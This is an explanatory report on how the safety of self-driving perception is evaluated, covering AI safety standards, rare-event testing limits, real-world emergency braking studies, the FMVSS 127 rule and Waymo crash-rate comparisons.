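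ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI components. Developers must derive safety requirements for the network, trace each one to requirements for the training data, analyze possible errors, test the network alone and in the vehicle, and monitor it in use. If they modify the network, they must approve it again before release. Tracing safety requirements to the data might have led SMIRK's developers to ask why the training images contained no construction workers.

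UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case that covers the whole vehicle throughout its life, including maintenance, software updates and the people who run the service. It lists many hazards and common mistakes that the case must address, and it calls for independent assessment. Developers choose their own methods and evidence.

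None of the four sets a minimum detection rate for pedestrians. Following them shows that a company has looked for hazards systematically and justified its own limits, so two compliant cars can have detectors of very different quality.

### The problem of rare events

The main objection to all these tests is that they can't contain enough rare events. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimate how many labeled images it would take to prove directly that perception is safe enough. They begin with one fatal accident per 250 million kilometers of human driving in Germany. One image for every 10 meters gives 25 billion images. They then multiply this number by three further factors:

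- 3, to be 95% confident even if the test shows no fatal error
- 10, because people will probably expect machines to be much safer than human drivers
- 2, because perception should account for no more than half of the acceptable risk

The result is 1.5 trillion images in the best case. Labeling them by hand would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. The factors of 10 and 2 are the researchers' assumptions, and companies now automate some of the labeling. Without those factors, the total is still 75 billion images, nearly two million times the number of labeled frames in nuScenes. Test driving has the same problem, because proving a low rate of fatal crashes takes an enormous number of miles.

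One way to reduce the necessary test data is to use redundant systems. Using two systems that fail independently would reduce it by a factor of almost 29,000 under Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, because each system could be allowed to fail far more often. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) makes a similar argument for cameras and radar, but acknowledges that bad weather affects both cameras and lidar.

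Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether neural networks fail independently. They trained pairs with different data, designs and starting weights to classify small images, and even the most diverse pairs had a correlation close to 0.60 between their errors. With that correlation, if each network fails once in 1,000 cases, both fail about once in 1,700 cases, so the second network prevents only 40% of the first one's failures. If their errors were independent, both would fail once in a million cases. Training the networks to make different errors could remove the correlation, but it also made them less accurate.

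These experiments used simple images, such as handwritten characters, so the correlation in a real car could be quite different. One experiment roughly imitated different sensors by giving networks views of the same object from different directions. Their errors were less correlated, but still far from independent. Different sensors can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the scene. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software that delays or freezes data before fusion, and calibration errors that shift positions while each sensor still appears to be working normally.

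Another reply is that testers can concentrate on dangerous situations instead of choosing situations at random, and can use a perception error model to make long gaps in detection more common. If the simulation makes a certain gap 1,000 times as frequent as in reality, each crash it causes counts as one thousandth of a crash. This method can estimate very low crash rates with far fewer runs, but the estimate is only as good as the error model and the choice of situations. Gottschalk and colleagues object that fatal crashes have happened in situations that people would not have considered dangerous, so testers could leave out such situations.

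Mathematical proof can cover some of the gaps between test images. For example, it can show that no fog below a certain density changes the network's output for any image in the test set. The proof applies only to those images and to the mathematical model of fog. Paterson and colleagues say that these methods don't yet work for the large networks common in industry, and that complete test coverage is unlikely for most real systems.

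The most practical response is to limit the system's use and expand it gradually. A car that drives slowly in a small, well-known area encounters fewer kinds of rare events, and its collisions tend to be less severe. The company can check each period of driving for missed detections before it raises the speed or enlarges the area. This moves part of the testing onto public roads, where other people share the risk without having agreed to it. The approach also works only if the company notices errors that didn't cause a crash, and Paterson and colleagues list how to design such monitoring as an open question.

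## What automatic emergency braking shows about the value of detection

Many cars on US roads have automatic emergency braking, and many others, including some of the same model, do not. Comparing the two groups' crashes is the closest thing to a controlled test of perception on real roads, because both groups have human drivers and differ mainly in whether the car can detect a hazard and brake for it.

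The comparison is weaker evidence about driverless cars. In a car with automatic emergency braking, the driver still avoids nearly every potential crash, and the system brakes only at the last moment. If such cars crash less, a driver with a detector is safer than a driver alone, but the detector may still be far too weak to replace the driver. For example, a system that missed half of all stopped cars could prevent many crashes as a backup, but it would be extremely dangerous if it drove the car by itself.

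Nobody assigned the cars to drivers at random. People who pay extra for a safety package may already be more careful drivers, which would make the system look more effective than it is. Cars with emergency braking also tend to be newer. But researchers usually know only whether the factory installed the system, so they count cars as equipped even if the driver has switched it off, which makes the system look less effective than it is.

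### Rear-end crashes

The largest study is *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the US regulator, NHTSA. It combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers with police crash reports from 16 states, using vehicle identification numbers to match each crashed car to its equipment record.

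The researchers did not know how far each car had traveled, so they used a second kind of crash as a stand-in for time on the road. A car's own emergency braking should help it avoid hitting the car in front, but it should make no difference to how often other drivers hit it from behind. The study therefore compares the ratio of these two kinds of crash in cars with and without the system:

| | Hit the car in front | Hit from behind | Ratio |
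|---|---|---|---|
| With emergency braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Without | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

Dividing 0.32 by 0.76 gives 0.42, an apparent reduction of 58%. Some of this gap has other causes, such as the age of the cars and their drivers. After adjusting for these, PARTS estimated a reduction of 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%. The interval is narrow because the sample is huge, but it reflects only chance. The estimate could still be biased if, for example, more careful drivers tend to buy cars with automatic emergency braking.

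The method could also exaggerate the benefit. If emergency braking makes a car stop more abruptly, other drivers might hit it from behind more often, which would raise the second number in the top row. A separate check suggests that this effect is small. According to NHTSA, PARTS research that used actual mileage found a 50% reduction, compared with 48% from crash counts alone. An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study of pickups in 25 states counted crashes per registered vehicle and found a similar benefit. Pickups with the system rear-ended other vehicles 43% less often, according to FI Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes Studies Say*.

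Every car with emergency braking in the PARTS data also had forward collision warning, so some of the benefit comes from drivers who braked when they heard the warning. The warning also depends on detection, so this matters little for judging perception. But the study cannot separate the effects of better detection from those of better brakes or better-timed warnings, and it does not distinguish camera-only systems from those that also use radar.

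Several results suggest that better systems prevent more crashes. The reduction in crashes grew from 46% in cars from model years 2015–2017 to 52% in those from 2021–2023. Models that failed NHTSA's track tests of emergency braking also prevented fewer crashes on the road, which is evidence that the tests reflect real-world performance. The benefit was smaller in the dark, in bad weather and on curves, where detection is harder. It was also smaller when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or large truck, although PARTS cautions that these samples are small.

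Other differences probably have little to do with perception. Effectiveness fell by about 4% for every 1,000 pounds of extra vehicle weight, and PARTS suggests that heavier vehicles may need more distance to brake.

### Injuries

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) repeats the analysis with crashes grouped by their worst injury. The table gives the estimated reductions, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. The last column covers crashes in which one vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle. That column's first row leaves out crashes without a reported injury, because police reports often miss them.

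| Worst injury in the crash | Rear-end crashes | Crashes with pedestrians or cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Any severity | 49.1% (48.5–49.7) | 8.5% (3.6–13.2) |
| Moderate or worse | 55.3% (53.8–56.8) | 7.9% (2.1–13.3) |
| Serious or fatal | 41.8% (36.2–46.9) | 10.0% (1.5–17.8) |

The reduction in rear-end crashes is larger for those with moderate injuries than for rear-end crashes overall. This makes sense, because a car that brakes too late to avoid a crash may still slow down enough to prevent injuries, in which case the crash counts in the first row but not the second.

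The benefit is probably smaller for serious and fatal crashes because many of them are extreme. PARTS notes that they can involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which these systems are not designed to handle. The estimate rose from 36.1% in the oldest group of cars to 44.3% in the newest, but the samples are too small to rule out chance. PARTS could not produce a stable estimate for fatal crashes alone.

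### Why the benefit for pedestrians is smaller and less certain

Emergency braking prevents a much smaller share of pedestrian crashes than of rear-end crashes. A car in front has usually been in view for a while before it brakes, but a pedestrian may appear only a second or two before the collision. In the stopping example, the car had just 1.5 seconds to respond to the person on the curb, so even with a perfect detector it would have had little time to spare.

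The size of the benefit is also in dispute. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), Jessica Cicchino of IIHS examined models on which pedestrian braking was optional, so she could compare otherwise similar cars. She analyzed crashes per insured vehicle and also used the same kind of crash ratio as PARTS. Cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022). The study covered nearly 1,500 crashes, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP), compared with about 17,000 in the PARTS analysis.

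The 27% figure is well above the top of the PARTS interval. Much of the disagreement may come from the statistical adjustments. The raw counts in the January 2025 PARTS study imply a 26% reduction in pedestrian crashes, almost the same as the IIHS result:

1 − (4,168 ÷ 290,485) ÷ (12,883 ÷ 660,072) = 0.26

After adjustment, the estimated benefit was only 9%. The adjustments removed about two thirds of the apparent benefit, compared with less than a sixth for rear-end crashes.

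Either study could be wrong. IIHS compared cars with and without the optional system, so some of the reduction it found could come from careful drivers being more likely to buy the system. PARTS had few recent cars without the system to compare against, so it assumed that the general improvement seen in 2015–2019 models continued at the same pace in later ones. If that improvement slowed, PARTS subtracted too much and underestimated the system's benefit. The pedestrian estimate is more sensitive to bias than the rear-end estimate. If pedestrian braking made other drivers hit these cars from behind 5% more often, the true reduction in pedestrian crashes would be about 4% instead of 9%, while a 49% reduction in rear-end crashes would shrink only to 46%.

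Both studies support the claim that pedestrian braking prevents some crashes. They leave open whether it prevents one in four or one in eleven.

### Darkness, speed and turns

The IIHS study found no difference in crash risk at night on roads without streetlights. This is a serious gap, because more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in those conditions, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). The study's abstract, reproduced by Safe Home Alabama, also reports no evidence of a benefit on roads with speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, or when the car was turning.

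Speed makes the task harder even in daylight. With the median delay of 1.17 seconds that Taylor measured in track tests, a car needs about 30 meters to stop from 50 km/h and 61 meters from 80 km/h. At the higher speed, the detector must find a pedestrian twice as far away, where the person covers a quarter as many pixels. During a turn, the pedestrian often approaches from the side of the camera's view, and the software has to predict a curved path to determine whether the car will hit them.

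PARTS found no significant difference between light and dark in the system's effect on pedestrian crashes, but this is only weak evidence against the IIHS result. Only about 4,200 of its pedestrian crashes involved cars with the system, which PARTS says may be too few to detect such differences. The IIHS study is even smaller, so it can't prove that the benefit in the dark is exactly zero.

Track tests measure nighttime performance more directly. When IIHS introduced a nighttime test in August 2022, four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating and more than half earned only a basic score or no credit (*Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, 2022). The Toyota Camry was among the good performers, so adequate night detection was available in a mass-market car.

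In the nighttime clothing tests by Kidd and Spivey, described earlier, results also varied between cars, and only one of the three avoided the mannequin almost every time. A crash study that averages over many models can therefore show little benefit in the dark even if some of the cars work well. However, those tests were run at 40 km/h, and a car that avoids the mannequin at that speed may still hit it at 80 km/h.

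In November 2026, NHTSA said that preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that current automatic emergency braking systems still have difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

### The price of detecting more

A carmaker could catch more of these pedestrians by lowering the confidence threshold for braking, but the car would then brake more often when no pedestrian is in the way. An invented example shows how quickly this unnecessary braking can increase. Suppose that in one year, a million cars face 1,000 situations in which a pedestrian is in the way and the driver won't react in time. The same cars pass 100 million harmless objects that look a little like a pedestrian in the road, such as shadows, signposts and people waiting at the curb.

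| Confidence needed to brake | Pedestrians missed | Needless stops | Extra stops per extra pedestrian detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 10 | – |
| 0.7 | 200 | 100 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 10,000 | 180 |

The first reduction in the threshold adds less than one needless stop for each extra pedestrian detected. The last adds 180 needless stops for each one, because harmless objects far outnumber real emergencies. At a threshold of 0.3, the detector misjudges only one harmless object in 10,000, yet more than 90% of its emergency stops are needless.

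Even so, the lowest threshold could be the best one if only injuries mattered. If one needless stop in 100 led to a rear-end crash, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would cause 90 more of these crashes. In the PARTS injury data, about 8% of rear-end crashes caused a moderate or worse injury, so roughly seven of the 90 would. Pedestrian crashes are far more dangerous, and if the car avoided all 50 additional pedestrians it detected, it would prevent more than 30 crashes with moderate or worse injuries.

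At a threshold of 0.3, the system would save 950 pedestrians from being hit, compared with 900 at 0.5. But if the extra false alarms led just over 5% of drivers to turn the system off, the gain would disappear.

Drivers switch off lane-keeping features more often than other aids, which PARTS raises as a possible reason for the features' weak results. Cars that only warn the driver about leaving the lane had no significant reduction in single-vehicle crashes off the road, and cars that also steer back into the lane had a 5% reduction. PARTS had no data on which drivers had turned the features off, so it could not tell how much this contributed.

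Better perception can reduce missed pedestrians and false detections at once, because it gives real pedestrians higher scores and shadows lower ones. Waiting for several frames to agree also removes many false detections, but it delays braking.

### Tesla's unexpected braking

The Tesla braking investigation that NHTSA closed in July 2026 shows how hard it is to measure the harm from false braking. The agency opened the case in 2022, when it had about 300 reports of unexpected deceleration in Model 3 and Model Y cars. Not all of these events are false emergency stops, since a car can also slow unexpectedly under cruise control. Tesla released software updates in early 2022 to address the problem. According to Reuters, NHTSA received 45 reports in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before it closed the case.

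The agency found that the braking did not move cars sideways in their lanes or bring following vehicles close enough to cause a collision. This supports the view that a short, unneeded slowdown is usually much less dangerous than a missed pedestrian. But drivers report such events voluntarily, so the 300 reports are probably only a fraction of the total, and some of the decline could come from owners who stopped complaining.

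The decline also doesn't show that the cars' perception improved. Tesla could have achieved it with a better detector, or by requiring more confidence before braking, which would have made the system miss more hazards. Complaints about unexpected braking can't show which happened, because drivers rarely know that a system missed a hazard unless they crash.

### The US braking standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) would require carmakers to do well on the hard cases. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 for new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, summarize its main requirements:

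- The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead of it at speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h).
- It must brake automatically at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph (72 km/h) for a pedestrian.
- It must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness.

With the delay that Taylor measured, a car needs about 88 meters to stop from 100 km/h. To meet the standard, a car must therefore detect at long range and decide quickly, so carmakers have less freedom to let the system wait for more evidence before braking.

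NHTSA estimates that the standard would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year. Those 360 deaths are less than 1% of the 40,901 on US roads in 2023. The figure is probably so low because almost all new cars already have some form of emergency braking, and the rule would mainly improve those systems.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. In November 2024, the agency clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in one pedestrian test but denied the other requests, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The group's president called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers, raise prices and do little for safety. The group sued in January 2025. In February, the court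 put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the rule, and the case was still on hold in April 2026.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for major carmakers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small manufacturers. In NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, agency head Jonathan Morrison says that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Despite the title, the extension is only a proposal, open for comment for 60 days after publication, and the 2029 deadline still applied in early December 2026.

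Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay", according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The group also found it odd that the government was speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking, while allowing more time for ordinary cars.

The evidence partly supports both sides. The PARTS results show steady but modest progress in preventing rear-end crashes and no statistically clear progress for pedestrians, which fits Morrison's description. The best cars in the IIHS night tests show that carmakers can do much better than the average, at least at low speed. By NHTSA's estimate, two years without the rule could eventually lead to about 700 more deaths if carmakers made no improvements in the meantime, though many probably would.

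Nobody has published how often cars that meet the standard would brake for no reason. NHTSA is now asking carmakers and the public for data on false braking and its risks, and for evidence on whether the requirements are practicable.

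## How often driverless fleets crash compared with people

Unlike automatic emergency braking, which backs up a human driver, a driverless fleet has to avoid crashes by itself, so researchers can compare its crash record directly with that of human drivers. So far they can do this well only for Waymo, because it publishes its mileage. On the city streets where Waymo operates, its cars crash much less often than people do. The size of the gap depends on the city, the type of crash and the human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads.

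### Building a fair comparison

A growing fleet can have more crashes each year even if its driving improves, so researchers divide crashes by miles driven. It is harder to count the same kinds of crashes for driverless cars and human drivers. Companies report driverless crashes to NHTSA under the Standing General Order, which until June 2025 covered almost any physical contact. One report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. People usually have to report a crash to the police only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds about $1,000, and they often don't report it even then.

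Including crashes too minor for an ordinary driver to report can reverse the comparison between driverless cars and people. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted 372 crashes that Waymo reported from about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the rate of 4.06 in police records for human drivers in the same areas. Most of the 372 were too minor for an ordinary driver to report, and without them Waymo's rate was 1.28, less than a third of the human rate.

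Researchers can also adjust the human crash count for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach police records, so 100 reported injury crashes correspond to about 147 actual ones (100 ÷ 0.68). Or researchers can compare only crashes that are hard to leave unreported, such as those in which an airbag deploys.

A driverless fleet's crash rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the human rate must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet with the lower figure would make one that drives exactly as well as people look almost 1.8 times as dangerous.

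Drivers crash more often per mile in dense city centers than in suburbs, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by the miles its own cars drive there. It can't do the same for time of day, because the public figures for human mileage are yearly averages.

### Waymo's figures through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the human benchmark for surface streets. The table gives rates per million miles, and its last column converts them into the approximate number of crashes Waymo's cars had and the number expected at the human rate.

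| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | Crashes, actual and expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 and 58 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 183 and 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80 and 437 |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% | 13 and 288 |

The figure for serious injuries is based on only about three crashes, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference from human drivers. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 85% to 99% fewer such crashes than human drivers have. The count can miss a serious crash if Waymo has not yet obtained the police report, but even adding ten missing crashes would leave the rate 78% below the human rate.

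Waymo corrects only the human rate for any reported injury to allow for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to 2.56, but the reduction falls only from 82% to 74%.

The next table divides the injury crashes by type.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
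| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Fewer crashes at intersections account for almost half of the total reduction. Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear, with either the Waymo or the other car in front. The 95% interval for the reduction in pedestrian crashes, based on seven Waymo crashes, is about 85% to 97%.

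A peer-reviewed earlier version of this analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and also found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo's vehicles did not have a significantly higher crash rate than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types. The result has held while the mileage has grown almost fivefold, although Waymo's own researchers produced both sets of figures.

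### The independent IIHS study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger took a different approach to the reporting problem in a study IIHS published in July 2026. They read the crash descriptions that all driverless-car companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates, crashes off public roads and events that weren't crashes, they had 736 left. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% qualified, even with doubtful cases counted as reportable.

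Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Teoh and colleagues compared them with about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements of human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways for both groups. The Waymo cars had 1.28 crash involvements per million miles and the human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

The human count is so large that almost all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes. The ratio of the two rates is 0.315, and its 95% interval is approximately:

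0.315 × e^(±1.96 ÷ √64) = 0.25 to 0.40

The reduction is therefore between 60% and 75%, if the researchers classified the crashes correctly. The table shows the results of an exact version of this calculation for each city.

| City | Waymo crashes | Million miles | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −84% to −66% |
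| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −58% to −4% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −89% to −37% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% | −87% to +274% |

The Austin result is based on two crashes, too few to estimate the crash rate precisely. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. In San Francisco, the interval only just excludes the human drivers' rate.

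The study's main weakness is that it relies on the researchers' judgment of which crashes were police-reportable. Waymo's rate would match the human one if 203 of its 372 reported crashes were police-reportable, which would mean the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of those 203. They probably did wrongly exclude some. The federal reports mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes the researchers rejected, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of those they considered clearly reportable. If these shares, which cover all companies, also hold for Waymo, the police were involved in about 83 of its driverless crashes, and its rate would be 59% lower than the human one.

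Results by crash type suggest that Waymo's cars rarely run into other vehicles. In two-vehicle crashes, they hit the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers also hit them from behind 40% less often, but the uncertainty interval for that estimate runs from 65% less to 3% more.

The study is too small to establish the risk to pedestrians and cyclists. It recorded one pedestrian crash, compared with about four expected at the human rate, and three cyclist crashes, compared with between two and three expected. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians and cyclists therefore comes mainly from the company's own analysis.

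### Why San Francisco looks so different

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while the IIHS data show 76% fewer injury crashes and 35% fewer crashes overall. Much of the difference comes from the benchmark for human drivers. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark is 1.33 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 1.69 in Los Angeles, almost the same as the IIHS figures of 1.33 and 1.73. In San Francisco, however, Waymo uses about 4.56 and IIHS uses 1.27.

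The IIHS benchmark for San Francisco covers an urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city during the study. Waymo's benchmark is closer to where its cars drive, but it depends on the company's weighting. Waymo's latest San Francisco injury rate of 0.67 is still 47% lower than the IIHS benchmark, or 64% lower with the correction for unreported crashes.

Police records may also make human drivers in the San Francisco area look safer than they are. More than half of the recorded crashes there caused an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. This suggests that a smaller share of minor crashes gets into police records around San Francisco, which would lower the human crash rate without affecting Waymo's. The 35% figure is therefore probably too low.

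### Insurance claims

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Di Lillo and colleagues from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general.

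The study also compared Waymo with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. These results imply that the newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, so vehicle age explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

Liability claims partly reflect who was responsible for a crash, because a driver who gets hit from behind rarely has to pay. This may be why the reductions in claims are larger than the 68% in the IIHS study. The two results are consistent if other drivers cause most of Waymo's remaining crashes. But Waymo took part in the insurance study, so that study is not fully independent evidence.

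### Comparing crash types without mileage

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, November 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. It can therefore include every company that reports to NHTSA, but it can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often overall. A language model sorted the companies' crash descriptions into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison covers 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, up to 576 of them driverless.

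Under every definition of a reportable crash, two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes. Depending on the definition, the driverless share was 23% to 46% of the human share for left turns across oncoming traffic, and 19% to 56% for single-vehicle crashes. The left-turn result is less certain because the model's accuracy in identifying those crashes can't be checked directly in the federal data.

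A smaller share of crashes can also mean a much lower crash rate. If a fleet crashes 68% less often than human drivers, and left-turn crashes make up half as large a share of its crashes, it has 84% fewer left-turn crashes per mile. Jang's results are therefore consistent with Waymo's figures for intersections and single-vehicle crashes.

For rear-end crashes, Jang divided the number of times a driverless car was the rear car by the number of times it was the front car. Among human drivers the ratio is 1, because every such crash has one rear car and one front car. For driverless cars it was 0.12, or about one to eight. Excluding Waymo, it was 0.14, but there were so few crashes that the interval runs from 0 to 0.45.

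A low ratio could also mean that driverless cars brake abruptly and cause other drivers to hit them. Jang found no sign of this, since driverless cars were stationary at impact no more often than human-driven cars, but this is a weak test because a car can be hit while it is still braking. The IIHS rates are better evidence. If abrupt braking were a large problem, other drivers should rear-end Waymo's cars more often per mile than they rear-end human-driven cars, but the estimated rate is 40% lower.

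Jang also found that tow records in the federal data can make driverless crashes look more serious than they were. Companies tow driverless cars after minor crashes because a damaged sensor can stop them from driving. Only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. When Jang counted every tow as a sign of a serious crash, backing crashes looked ten times overrepresented. This result disappeared when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

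Another problem is that the companies write the crash descriptions themselves. In 26 crashes, the coded contact points showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model classified only seven that way from the text. Jang therefore used the coded fields for the rear-end analysis. Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of text to decide who struck whom, so they may have undercounted crashes in which a Waymo hit another car.

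### Objections to the comparison

Waymo supplies both the crash reports and the mileage, and even the IIHS study uses its mileage. The law requires the crash reports, but companies don't always comply fully. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, entered into a consent order with NHTSA after failing to fully report a crash involving a pedestrian. However, for Waymo's crash rate to be as high as that of human drivers in the IIHS study, its true mileage would have to be less than a third of what it reported. Waymo also publishes the identifier of each crash it counts, so outsiders can check its totals against NHTSA's files.

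IIHS is independent of Waymo, but two of the study's three authors worked with Waymo researchers to write a checklist for such comparisons. The groups therefore share some views about method, but they handled unreported crashes differently and chose different benchmarks.

The human benchmark covers all drivers, including those who are drunk, distracted or speeding, so a fleet could beat it and still drive worse than a careful, sober person. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect of replacing today's driving, and that nobody knows how many miles impaired drivers travel. The comparison is fair for judging whether robotaxis reduce crashes, but it doesn't show that they drive as well as a good driver.

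Suppose, for illustration, that impaired and reckless drivers cause 30% of crashes but drive only 5% of the miles. The remaining drivers would then crash at 0.70 ÷ 0.95 = 74% of the average human rate. Waymo's rate in the IIHS study was 68% below that average, so it would be 57% below the rate for these remaining drivers.

Robotaxis often drive without passengers, so there may be nobody inside to get hurt in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. According to Jang, empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human-driven crashes injure someone.

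Counting Waymos that were empty when they crashed exaggerates the reduction in injuries, but it doesn't explain most of it. Among the occupied Waymos in the IIHS study, 15 of 33 crashes caused an injury or had an unknown outcome. If the empty cars had carried people and had the same share of such crashes, Waymo's total would rise from 21 to about 29. Its rate would then be about 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. Empty seats also don't reduce injuries to pedestrians, and a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

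Empty driving also complicates the comparison, because a passenger's trip requires extra miles to reach the pickup point. If half of all miles are empty, a fleet with 68% fewer crashes per mile has only about 37% fewer per mile of passenger travel. Waymo doesn't publish its share of empty miles. This matters most when a robotaxi replaces a private car, because human taxi and ride-hail drivers also cover empty miles.

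Robotaxis could also add traffic. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, they would increase the number of these crashes only if they drove more than five and a half miles for each human-driven mile they replaced. Waymo states that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased, which is the wrong calculation. A robotaxi trip that replaces a train ride replaces no human driving, so it adds some crash risk however well the car drives.

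**Freeways and faster roads.** The studies cover surface streets only. In the areas IIHS studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways.

Even without freeways, the mix of roads differs. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Waymo probably drives a larger share of its miles on slow streets, which would make its crashes less severe. Nobody has published the mileage by speed limit needed to correct for this. Lighting is less likely to bias the comparison in Waymo's favor, since 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human crashes.

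Waymo's totals combine every version of its software and hardware since it began driverless service. A bad update could raise the crash rate for several weeks without noticeably changing an average over 271 million miles. The totals are therefore better evidence of how the fleet has performed so far than of how safe the current version is.

### How many miles without a death?

Fatal crashes are too rare for the same kind of comparison. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles of non-freeway driving, or one per 45 million miles. Waymo had none in the study's 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would have had about a one-in-three chance of also having none.

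If a fleet has the human rate r, its chance of driving m miles without a fatal crash is e^(−rm). To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, this chance must fall below 5%:

m = 3.0 ÷ r = 3.0 × 45.35 million = 136 million miles

Each fatal crash raises the requirement, even if another driver caused it, because the human figure also counts every vehicle involved.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below the human one |
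|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 286 million |
| 3 | 352 million |

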